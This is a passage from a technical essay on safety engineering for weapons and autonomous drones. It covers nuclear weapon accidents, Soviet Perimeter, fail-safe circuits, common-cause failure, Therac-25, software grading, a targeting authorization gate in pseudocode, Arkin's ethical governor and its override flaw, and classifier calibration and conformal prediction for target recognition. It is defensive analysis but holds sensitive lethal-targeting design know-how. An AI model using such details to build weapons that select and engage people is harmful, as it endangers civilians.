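When searchers dug up weapon 2, its arm/safe switch read "arm", but its parachute had not opened, its timer had not finished and its high-voltage battery had not fired. Bickelman found that the impact had wrecked the inside of the switch, and that the contacts had apparently never reached the armed position. The National Security Archive's summary of another Sandia report on the crash at first stated that the weapon "could have detonated" if the shock had not damaged those contacts, wording that still appears at Boing Boing (2014). The updated version, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), describes weapon 2 as "not close to detonation".

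So Maggelet is probably right about weapon 2 and too confident about weapon 1. How close weapon 1 came to detonating depends on the chance that the breakup would put 28 volts on the wrong wire, which nobody knows. If that chance was one in a thousand, and the high-voltage switch would not have stopped the firing signal, the bomb was a thousand times more likely to detonate in a crash than Walske's later limit allowed.

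The Goldsboro accident also exposed a weakness in relying on environmental conditions to unlock a weapon. Weaver asks how a sensor can distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one. At Goldsboro, a single event operated the pins, the generator, the pressure switches and the timer, because falling out of a broken aircraft subjects a bomb to much the same conditions as being dropped by a crew.

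### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, widely known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. A missing signal would help make a launch possible, whereas at Goldsboro the missing signal from the crew kept the bomb safe. Command missiles would transmit launch orders to the rest of the arsenal. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified a test of the system on 13 November 1984 and described it as able to launch thousands of warheads automatically.

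Later accounts include a person in the launch process. Officials first had to switch the system on during a crisis, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they found any, the system checked its links to the General Staff. According to an account quoted by Gizmodo, if the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down. If the links had failed, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

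That officer could refuse. Yarynich, who had helped to build Perimeter, stressed to Thompson (2009) that the people in the bunker "can" launch. He added that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile engineer, gave a similar account in a 1993 interview, summarised in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Surikov's team had designed an automatic trigger, and two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on another general's advice, apparently after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

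Both accounts are recollections, and the second survives as an interviewer's notes. Still, two insiders agree that the military considered automatic launch and rejected it, so the evidence better supports a human decision. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". The part about national leadership fits the insiders' accounts, since the officer in the bunker would act without it. Thompson doubts how much the human role mattered, because the officer would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground with evidence that the country had just been destroyed.

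Like a fuze, Perimeter needed several conditions at once. But one of them was a broken communications link, which a cable fault could cause as well as a bomb. The Soviets accepted this risk because a wrongful refusal would have left a real attack unanswered. Surikov claimed that well-informed Soviet leaders did not trust their forces to survive an American attack and respond, and therefore leaned towards striking first. A leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, so Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely, while adding the risk that a fault would help trigger one.

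### Industrial circuits that stop when the power does

Most factories design their machines to stop when a signal is lost. In a *de-energize-to-trip* circuit, the machine can run only while current flows. For example, an electromagnet may hold a furnace's fuel valve open against a spring. If a sensor detects too much pressure, it cuts the current and the spring shuts the valve. A broken wire or a power failure also shuts the valve, so these faults leave the furnace in a safe state. An *interlock* makes an action impossible until a condition is met. A switch can, for instance, keep a metal press from moving until its guard door is closed.

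Engineers don't use this arrangement everywhere. Many systems that flood a room with fire-suppressing gas need power to trip, because a power cut shouldn't release gas on the people inside. The choice depends on which state is safe, and a ship under missile attack may have no safe state.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each protective function one of four safety integrity levels based on how rarely it fails. For a function that is needed no more than about once a year, level 1 means it fails on fewer than one demand in 10, level 2 on fewer than one in 100, level 3 on fewer than one in 1,000 and level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000. For functions in frequent or constant use, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and one per 100 million hours at level 4.

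### Two checks with a shared cause

A single check that fails only once in a million demands is expensive to build, and its failure rate is almost impossible to prove. Weaver describes the usual alternative, which is to combine two checks that each fail once in 1,000. If a weapon fires only when both checks permit it, and their failures are independent, both will wrongly permit a shot once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

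Failures are often not independent. The two checks may share a power supply, a circuit board, a camera or a programmer's misunderstanding. Users of IEC 61508 commonly estimate the share of each check's failures that come from a cause that defeats both, and call it β. If each check fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is then

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

When q is one in 1,000, even a small β makes a large difference. The last column is based on a force whose checks receive 1,000 demands a day.

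| Failures with a shared cause (β) | Both checks wrongly permit | Average time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 days |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 500 days |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 days |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 days |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day |

When β is 10%, adding a third check with the same weakness reduces the risk by less than 1%, because the shared cause defeats all three. Reducing β to 1% instead cuts the risk to about a ninth. A designer with money for one more safeguard will therefore usually reduce risk more by making the existing two less alike, perhaps by giving one its own sensor and power supply and building it without software.

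### Therac-25 and the grading of software

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, lacked this kind of difference between its checks. It treated patients either with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target in front of the patient. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks blocked the strong beam unless the machine was set up correctly. The Therac-25's designers relied on software for much of that protection. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of their injuries, according to a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

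In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the software did not register the correction. The patient received about 100 times the intended dose, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". Operators were used to harmless error messages, so the one in Tyler pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

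An overdose in Yakima, Washington, the next January had a different cause. The software checked the position of the machine's turntable only when a certain counter was not zero, which made the design fail-open. The counter went up by one on each pass through a set-up routine, but it could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

The Therac-20's software also contained the fault behind the Tyler accident. At the University of Chicago, students' erratic typing kept blowing the machine's fuses, but nobody received an overdose because the hardware stopped the machine from firing. For years, nobody connected the blown fuses with a fault in the program.

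The manufacturer's safety analysis had estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy, without counting programming errors. By contrast, Redington explains that American fuze reviewers follow guidance that puts software's probability of failure at around 100%. A fuze with a software-controlled trigger can pass review only if hardware that rarely fails must also permit the explosion.

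MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general system safety standard, grades software by how much control it has over a hazard, not by its probability of failure. Category 1 software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can intervene in time. In category 2, an independent safeguard or a person can still intervene. Category 3 software issues commands that something else must complete, and there are redundant safeguards against each hazard. Category 4 software only supplies information for an operator to use, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

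Under the standard, the amount of work developers must do depends on this category and the severity of the possible harm. If the harm could be death, the strictest requirements apply to software in categories 1 and 2, and engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and then test it in depth. Category 4 software that could contribute to a death still needs in-depth testing, but engineers can skip analysing the detailed design and code.

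This gives a weapon's designer a reason to add a human operator. A drone whose software can fire by itself belongs in category 1. If an operator has to approve each shot, the designer might argue that the drone belongs in category 3 or 4, which would mean less work. But if the operator sees only the software's label for the target, β in the table above is close to 100%, and the weapon has one check instead of two.

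### The limit of hardware refusal

Suppose the drone following the truck has all of these protections. Its detonator stays out of line until a catapult launch and sustained airspeed have released two locks. A strong link blocks the firing circuit until the operator enters a code, and a relay disconnects the circuit if the power dips. If the operator enters the code and the drone dives at the truck, which turns out to be carrying a family, every part of the hardware has still worked correctly.

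These devices respond to acceleration, pressure, voltage and patterns of pulses. Whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is inside, what they are doing and what the commander could have known, none of which a switch can detect. A fuze with ten locks would arm over the family just as it would over a tank. Hardware can make it very unlikely that a weapon fires without a command, but it does not change p, the probability that the target is lawful.

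Hardware can limit when and where a drone can act on a wrong decision. A timer that permanently disarms the warhead after 20 minutes, or a battery too small to carry the drone more than ten kilometres, works even if the software misidentifies a truck. But within those limits, the drone can still hit an ambulance or a school bus instead of a tank.

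## How a permission to use force is issued, checked and ended

Hardware cannot distinguish an ambulance from a tank, so a permission has to set the limits on what a drone may attack, and software has to check every proposed shot against that permission. This software, called the *authorization gate*, sits between the part of the machine that chooses targets and the part that fires. It keeps the weapon off unless every check passes.

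### Issuing the permission

Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers that enemy crews are driving along a valley road. The commander gives an armed drone this permission:

| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| Target type | Truck-mounted rocket launcher, with p of at least 0.95 |
| Area | The road between the two bridges |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:20 |
| Weapon | The drone's small guided missile |
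| Shots | 2 |

If the software confuses launchers with fuel tankers, the area and time limits confine the mistake to one road for 20 minutes, and the shot limit to two vehicles. The permission also includes a serial number and the commander's identity, so the gate can confirm who issued it and the commander can recall it.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that autonomous software engage only targets that an authorized human has defined in advance. A weapon should fire only with the consent of a person, or of controlling software that applies criteria an operator has set or verified. The guide is advisory, but programmes that depart from it should record their reasons.

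*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology built for issuing permissions. The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which a server checks. The operator then picks a mission that a superior has already authorized. The screen shows, one at a time, the circumstances in which the robot must fire, along with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each circumstance. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility.

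In a feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user, and the system displayed the right rules for two missions. This was an easy test to pass. People can tick a box without reading the text beside it, and the test did not measure whether operators understood the rules or followed them better.

### Checking a proposed shot

When the drone's targeting software proposes a shot, the gate might run a check like this:

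```
answer = REFUSE
if all of these are known to be true:
    the permission is genuine and nobody has recalled it
    no field is missing, and no two fields conflict
    the target is of the permitted type, with p high enough
    the missile would land inside the area
    the missile would land within the time window
    the weapon is the permitted one
    at least one shot remains
then:
    subtract one from the shots remaining
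    answer = ALLOW, for this shot only
return answer
```

At 14:07 the drone finds a launcher halfway between the bridges. The software estimates p at 0.97, the position fix is one second old, and the missile needs 20 seconds to arrive. All seven conditions are true, so the gate allows the shot, and one shot remains.

At 14:19:50 a second launcher appears in the same place, with p at 0.98. The missile would land at 14:20:10, ten seconds after the permission ends, so the gate refuses. If the launcher then fires on a town, this was a wrongful refusal. A human pilot might have fired anyway, but the gate has no information about whether the commander chose 14:20 as a round number or because friendly troops reach the bridge then. The drone can request an extension, and probably should have done so a few minutes earlier.

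Updates to a permission can also conflict. If one update extends the window to 14:40, another ends it at 14:10, and the drone cannot tell which is newer, the gate should refuse until someone resolves the conflict. Musandu (2014) proposes a similar safeguard for a different design. Each time the weapon senses a target, its software generates a time-stamped "codified key" describing what it found, and the key triggers a rule such as "forbidden" or "invite a human operator to attack". If one key triggers several rules, the system cancels any resulting action not yet carried out and waits for a new key.

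The words "known to be true" in the check matter because two conditions that look equivalent can behave differently when a sensor fails. A programmer could write the area check as "if the target is more than 200 metres from the road, refuse". If the position sensor fails, the distance may become the special value "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether that value is greater than 200 gives "false", so the check doesn't refuse and the shot goes ahead (the gate fails open). If the programmer instead writes "continue only if the target is at most 200 metres from the road", the test also gives "false", but now the system refuses (the gate fails closed).

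The gate subtracts each shot from the number still permitted before it allows the drone to fire. If the power is cut between these two steps, the drone can't use a missile it was permitted to fire. If the steps were reversed, a power cut could let the drone fire a third shot that nobody authorized.

Engineers can test a gate this small completely. Each of the seven conditions can be true, false or unknown, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, only one of which should allow the shot. For larger systems, engineers can use *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that another program can reach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes the use of model checking to prove properties of the plans an autonomous aircraft would choose. These methods can show that the gate handles its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are accurate.

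The gate should also be separate from the software that proposes shots, since a fault in a shared program could corrupt both. The Department of Defense guide recommends physical and functional partitions around safety-related software. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for AI agents in business software.

### Arkin's ethical governor

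Ronald Arkin's team at Georgia Tech designed a more ambitious gate, the *ethical governor*, with funding from the US Army Research Office. A robot's controller proposes an action, and the governor either passes it to the weapons or replaces it with a nonlethal one. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit the ethical governor as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

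Each of the governor's constraints is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's *rules of engagement*, which are a military's orders about when its forces may fire. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on the mission. Each constraint contains a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the formula for protecting cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

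Software turns the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into statements such as "target is within the kill zone". The governor then evaluates every active constraint. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, it lets a lethal action proceed to the next step only when

not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ).

The robot may take a lethal action only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition bars it. If the law would allow the robot to attack an enemy convoy but no obligation covers the convoy, the robot lets it pass. Arkin and colleagues concede that permissibility alone could conceivably be enough. They also require an obligation so that a named person has accepted responsibility for each kind of attack.

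The governor's two lists have opposite defaults. A robot with no obligations on file never fires, so the list of obligations is default-deny. Prohibitions are default-permit because they stop an attack only when the evidence triggers them. If the software treats a statement as false when it has no evidence for it, a hospital missing from the map gets no protection. A designer could fix much of this by requiring positive evidence of safety, such as a map updated that day that shows no hospital within the blast radius.

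If an action passes both lists, the governor checks *proportionality*, meaning whether the harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release position that would stop the target with the least harm, skipping positions that break a prohibition. It then compares that harm with a table, which allows no collateral damage for a target whose military importance is 1 out of 5 and allows high damage for a target rated 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

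The governor's search for a weapon stops at the first acceptable one, which may not be the least harmful. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound guided bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile was 20% effective and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The governor might select the bomb even where the missile would endanger no civilians.

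### What the demonstrations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it recognised. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The team based the scenario on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was a cultural landmark.

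In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. An obligation required the attack and no prohibition barred it outright. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's importance was 2 out of 5. The table allowed low collateral damage for a target of that importance, so the governor approved the attack.

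In these runs, the rules worked as written when the simulator supplied accurate evidence. The result in the taxi case also depended on values entered in a table beforehand, which the team described as purely hypothetical. A different entry would have stopped the attack. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* states that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional.

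In his 2007 report, Arkin called the project's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He later told Hyman, a technology journalist, that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback", so it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the design. Arkin and a colleague reused the basic architecture to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

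### Overriding the governor

People can overrule the governor in either direction, but allowing an attack is harder than stopping one. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. To allow an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorized people must each send a coded message, and neither message may originate on the robot. The operator must also read and check off every constraint the attack would violate, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that allows blocked attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

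The prototype's logic is simple. An override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

An override that reverses the governor's decision is hazardous if it stays on while that decision changes. Suppose the governor approves an attack on a truck and the operator switches on the override to stop the attack. The truck then pulls up beside a hospital, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". The override is still on, so it reverses the new decision and permits the attack the operator meant to stop. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the system applied it again every time the governor's decision changed.

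Separate signals for permitting and stopping fire are safer. The weapon could fire only if nobody has pressed stop and either the governor or two authorized people allow it, so a stop would always override a permission.

### Lawful attacks that the gate would block

Musandu objects that the governor could become a "choke" that prevents many legitimate attacks, because real battles contain more situations than programmers can write rules for. For example, if a commander forgets to list a type of rocket launcher, the governor would block legitimate attacks on it. Musandu also objects that the governor would slow down a weapon that is valuable partly because it is fast.

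A gate that requires every check to pass can block many lawful shots even if each check is rarely wrong. Suppose each of the seven conditions in the valley-road gate wrongly fails for 2% of lawful shots, independently of the others. The gate then blocks 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, of lawful shots. With 20 such conditions, it would block about a third. Musandu gives no measurements of how often Arkin's governor would block lawful shots, and Arkin's two scenarios are far too few to estimate the rate. Still, this calculation suggests that designers should justify each check they add and measure how often it wrongly fails.

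The gate is more useful if it can show which check failed. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes this as an advantage of systems built on constraints. An operator who sees "target type not listed" can ask the commander to correct the permission, which can be done in a few minutes. That may be soon enough to strike a parked launcher, but it is too late to stop a missile eight seconds away.

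### Wrong inputs

A more serious objection is that the gate only checks information supplied by other software. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point about Arkin's governor. The laws of war protect civilians unless they are taking part in the fighting, and allow soldiers to be targeted unless they have surrendered. Before the governor can apply either rule, other software has to identify the person on camera as a civilian or a soldier and determine whether they are fighting or have surrendered.

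In the design by Arkin's team, the robot assigns a certainty to each identification and compares it with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can try to get a better look. But the team described accurate identification as a major assumption of their research and did not test it.

In the earlier radar example, a flagged track had only about a 32% chance of being hostile. If the radar software reports that track as "hostile, certainty 0.95", the gate will accept it, even though the gate is working correctly. An enemy who can supply false inputs may also be able to satisfy every check. The gate is still worth having because its limits on area, time and number of shots hold even when the identification is wrong, provided that the drone has the correct position and time.

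### What ends a permission

The valley-road permission ends at 14:20, or earlier if the drone fires both missiles or the commander recalls it. Losing the position fix should only suspend the permission, since the gate can resume its checks if the fix returns before 14:20.

A recall needs a working radio link. If the link fails at 14:05, the commander can't cancel the permission, so even if they change their mind, the drone may keep attacking until the permission expires 15 minutes later. The time limit therefore also limits how long the drone can act on outdated orders. A designer could shorten this period by making the permission lapse unless the drone receives a renewal every minute. The commander could then end the permission without a link by not renewing it, but an enemy could also make the drone refuse to attack by jamming the link.

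The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot keep within its limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The 2012 version of this clause covered only time limits. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the new version adds geography and leaves room for other limits. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the clause as barring autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The new wording is softer in one respect, because testing and training must now provide "sufficient confidence" in this behaviour rather than "ensure" it.

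The 2023 text also dropped the Department of Defense's 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose new targets after losing its link. The definitions preserve some of the rule's effect, since a drone designed to do that would count as autonomous and face different approval rules. But they only classify weapons and don't replace the old rule's design requirement.

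The 2023 directive also made communications links more important. According to Scharre, the earlier version assumed that people would be near a supervised autonomous defence system and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version allows such systems to defend bases from a distance, and to defend unmanned vehicles, without the special senior approval once required. A supervised weapon must still, by definition, be one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. If the operator can stop it only by radio, the weapon no longer meets the definition when the radio fails, which is when the terminate-or-ask clause matters most.

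### Mines that expire

Landmines are an older example of weapons that have to stop working without a signal. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that permanently disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

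If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the treaty allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct by day 30 and up to 10 to still work on day 120. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the back-up mechanism can fail in no more than one in 100 of those. These figures come from design requirements, not from counts in real minefields.

Self-deactivation, the back-up, is more instructive for drone designers than self-destruction. A self-destruct mechanism has to act to end the danger, so a broken part can leave the mine live. A mine that depends on a battery becomes harmless when the battery dies, much as a furnace valve closes when its current stops. The treaty also bans fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device that can keep working after the mine has deactivated. Such a device goes off when someone tampers with the mine, so it could still injure a person who picked it up.

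The protocol let states delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires an expiry mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no maximum failure rate. An expiry date limits how long a default-permit weapon is dangerous, but the weapon is still permitted to use force by default until then.

### Where the machine goes after a refusal

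A drone that has refused to fire is still in the air with a live missile. The Department of Defense guide recommends that unmanned systems enter a preconfigured safe state after a failure that affects safety. It defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for what the machine is doing and where. The guide counts "weapons armed" as unsafe in a warehouse but safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack.

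The guide leaves the choice of state to each programme, and every option has dangers:

| Safe state | Reason to choose it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | The link or position fix may come back | Fuel runs out, or the enemy shoots the drone down over a town |
| Return to base | The owner recovers the drone and its missiles | A bad position fix sends it to the wrong place, or it lands with a missile that could go off |
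| Ditch | The flight ends at a time and place somebody chose | It hits people on the ground, or leaves explosives for someone to find |
| Disarm | The missile can no longer explode on command | A brief fault ends the mission, and the drone can still crash into someone |

The guide lists an unsafe return to base among its safety concerns, and a military safety briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, adds vehicles that go out of range or are lost to the enemy. The guide also advises treating a machine as unsafe until somebody verifies that it is in a safe state. A ground crew should therefore approach a returning drone as if its missile were armed, whatever status the drone last sent.

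A sensible design uses the options in sequence. When the valley-road drone loses its link and has no valid permission, it could immediately switch its missiles to safe in a way an operator can later reverse. If it has fuel for 20 minutes and needs 12 to get home, it could loiter for five minutes trying to restore the link and keep three minutes in reserve. It would then fly home along a route that avoids towns. If it could no longer reach the base, it would fly to an empty field that the operator had chosen before take-off. The guide supports part of this design, recommending that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

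Self-destruction is another option, but a dangerous one. Under Musandu's rules, a weapon disarms itself if civilians capture it and blows itself up if the enemy does. The weapon would have to tell whether the person holding it is a civilian or an enemy soldier. An explosion next to a person is a force action, so it should have to pass the gate like any other.

### Actions that need no permission

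Musandu's rules also show why the gate shouldn't control everything. One rule requires disarming a weapon that can no longer move, and another requires destroying it. A drone that breaks down on the ground triggers both. Under the rule for contradictions, the system would cancel both actions and leave the weapon live. Refusing to act on contradictory instructions is sensible when the action is firing a missile, but not when one of the actions is to disarm.

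A few protective actions should remain available even if the gate crashes: switching the weapon to safe, breaking off an attack, steering away from a collision, and sending an alarm with the drone's position. None of them uses force against anyone. If they needed the gate's approval, a crash could leave a drone on its attack run with its warhead armed. Arkin's one-person stop follows the same principle, and the Department of Defense guide calls for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state.

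Shooting down a missile that is about to hit a ship protects people, but it is still a force action, and a broken gate cannot check it. The designers could add a second, simpler gate with its own radar and a standing permission that covers only objects approaching the ship faster than any airliner flies. A friendly fighter jet approaching at that speed would still be at some risk. If the designers instead let the guns fire without a check whenever the main gate fails, the weapon is fail-open. This may be the right choice for a ship with 300 people aboard, but the captain should know that the weapon works this way.

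An unmanned drone has a much weaker claim to such an exception. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot doesn't need to plead self-defence and can put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. If someone shoots at a drone whose gate has failed, the drone can fly away, and if it doesn't escape, its owner loses a machine.

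## When a learned classifier should decline to decide

The authorization gate on the valley road allows a shot only if the drone's classifier is at least 95% confident that the vehicle is a rocket launcher. This protects other vehicles only if the classifier's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. A *learned classifier* is a program that gets its rules from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that its confidence will drop in those cases.

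### Confidence that stays high

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the vehicles it labels with 99% confidence, 99% should be labelled correctly. Engineers can check this on labelled images kept out of the training data, but the result holds only for images of the same kind. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use, such as a change in terrain, weather or camera angle. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany. It could give wrong answers there with high confidence, with nothing to alert the operator.

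Suppose the army tested the drone's classifier in a desert but uses the drone in the valley, where farmers carry irrigation pipes on their trucks. As before, a missed target counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful engagement as 19.

| | Desert | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the classifier reports | 99% | 99% |
| How often it is right | 99% | 80% |
| Passes the 95% threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful engagements per 1,000 shots | 10 | 200 |
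| Expected loss from firing | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Expected loss from holding fire | 0.99 | 0.8 |

The drone should hold fire in the valley, but the gate lets all of these shots through. Raising the threshold to 98% would not stop them, because the classifier reports 99% confidence. With a few hundred labelled images from the valley, engineers could correct that figure to 80%, and the gate would then block the shots. The army may not have those images before the drone's first flight there.

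### Selective classification

In *selective classification*, the program answers only when its confidence passes a cut-off. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher cut-off reduces coverage, and engineers hope it also reduces the error.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 test images, and engineers set the cut-off so that it declines the 300 images with the lowest confidence. If 85 of the mistakes are among those 300, the classifier gets 15 of the other 700 wrong, and its error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 300 will contain only about 30 of them, and declining those images will leave the error rate at about 10%.

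The method can come with a statistical guarantee. If engineers fix the cut-off, run the classifier on fresh test images and find no mistakes among the *n* it answers, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such images is below about 3/*n*. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 answered images without a mistake, and below 0.1% about 3,000. The guarantee holds only if the images in use come from the same source as the test images, so 3,000 correct answers in the desert would not guarantee a low error rate in the valley.

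### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a detector that flags images unlike the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it chooses a label. The detector measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images, and rejects the image if the distance is too great. Engineers might set the limit so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images. They can measure that figure, but they cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch, because that depends on which ones the system encounters.

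Some unfamiliar images are much easier to detect than others. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses radar images of ten classes of target from MSTAR, a standard collection for target recognition, along with simulated versions of them. Its other test data include 7,200 photographs from a collection of everyday objects and 7,200 images of random noise, which is easy for a detector to reject. According to the paper, viewing targets from a higher angle shortens their shadows, which may be enough to shift the data. A drone could cause that shift by climbing to avoid gunfire.

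*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists new target types, unseen imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the things a radar recognition system should handle. An enemy can produce any of the three on purpose. Decoys are even harder for the detector because they are designed to look familiar.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Engineers start with, say, 99 labelled images that the classifier has not trained on. They score each image as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th. If that score is 0.8, the set for each new image includes every label with a score of 0.8 or less, meaning a confidence of at least 0.2.

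If the classifier gives a vehicle 65% for launcher, 30% for fuel tanker and 5% for ambulance, the set is {launcher, tanker}, and the gate should refuse. If it gives 93% for launcher, the set is {launcher}, and the gate can go on to its other checks.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the engineers chose, here 5%. The proof needs the data to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the 99 old images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score then has the same chance of landing in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of landing in the lowest 95, and in that case the set includes the correct label. The proof needs no assumption about how good the classifier is. A poor classifier produces longer sets, and so more refusals.

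The guarantee covers only the average over all vehicles, which is not enough for a weapon. Suppose 150 launchers, 50 ambulances and 800 ordinary trucks use the road. A classifier could give every truck a correct set and give {launcher} to every launcher and every ambulance. Its sets would be right for 950 of the 1,000 vehicles, which satisfies the guarantee, but a quarter of the vehicles it labels {launcher} would be ambulances.

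Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating each class separately, so that the 95% applies to ambulances too. That takes at least 19 labelled ambulances, and 99.9% coverage would take at least 999. Small samples also make coverage less dependable. With 99 calibration images, actual coverage could easily be 92% instead of 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that real coverage can fall below the nominal level.

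Exchangeability is the more serious weakness. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of it "all too common". In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on ordinary test data but failed when the researchers changed only how common each class was. If an army sent its launchers elsewhere, the mix of classes on the valley road would change in the same way.

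A designer can calibrate for the worst case instead. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on images from 26 domains with three classes in each. The standard method fell below the intended coverage in some test environments. The worst-case version met it in all of them but far exceeded it, which for a weapon would generally mean larger prediction sets and more refusals. The paper's own methods adapted to the mix of domains and maintained coverage with less excess. They still need calibration data from the relevant domains, which would not include an enemy's new camouflage.

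*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to aircraft that find a runway by camera. The method is harder to use for this task because the output includes a box around the runway as well as a label. A drone that has to locate a truck would face the same difficulty. However, exchangeability is a much safer assumption for an airliner than for a weapon, because airliners don't face opponents who disguise objects to fool them.

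### A simple monitor over a complex controller

*Runtime assurance* limits what a machine can do with a wrong answer. A complex controller flies a drone while a small monitor, simple enough for engineers to prove correct, tracks the drone's position, speed and the time. If the controller is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup program that brings the drone to a safe state.

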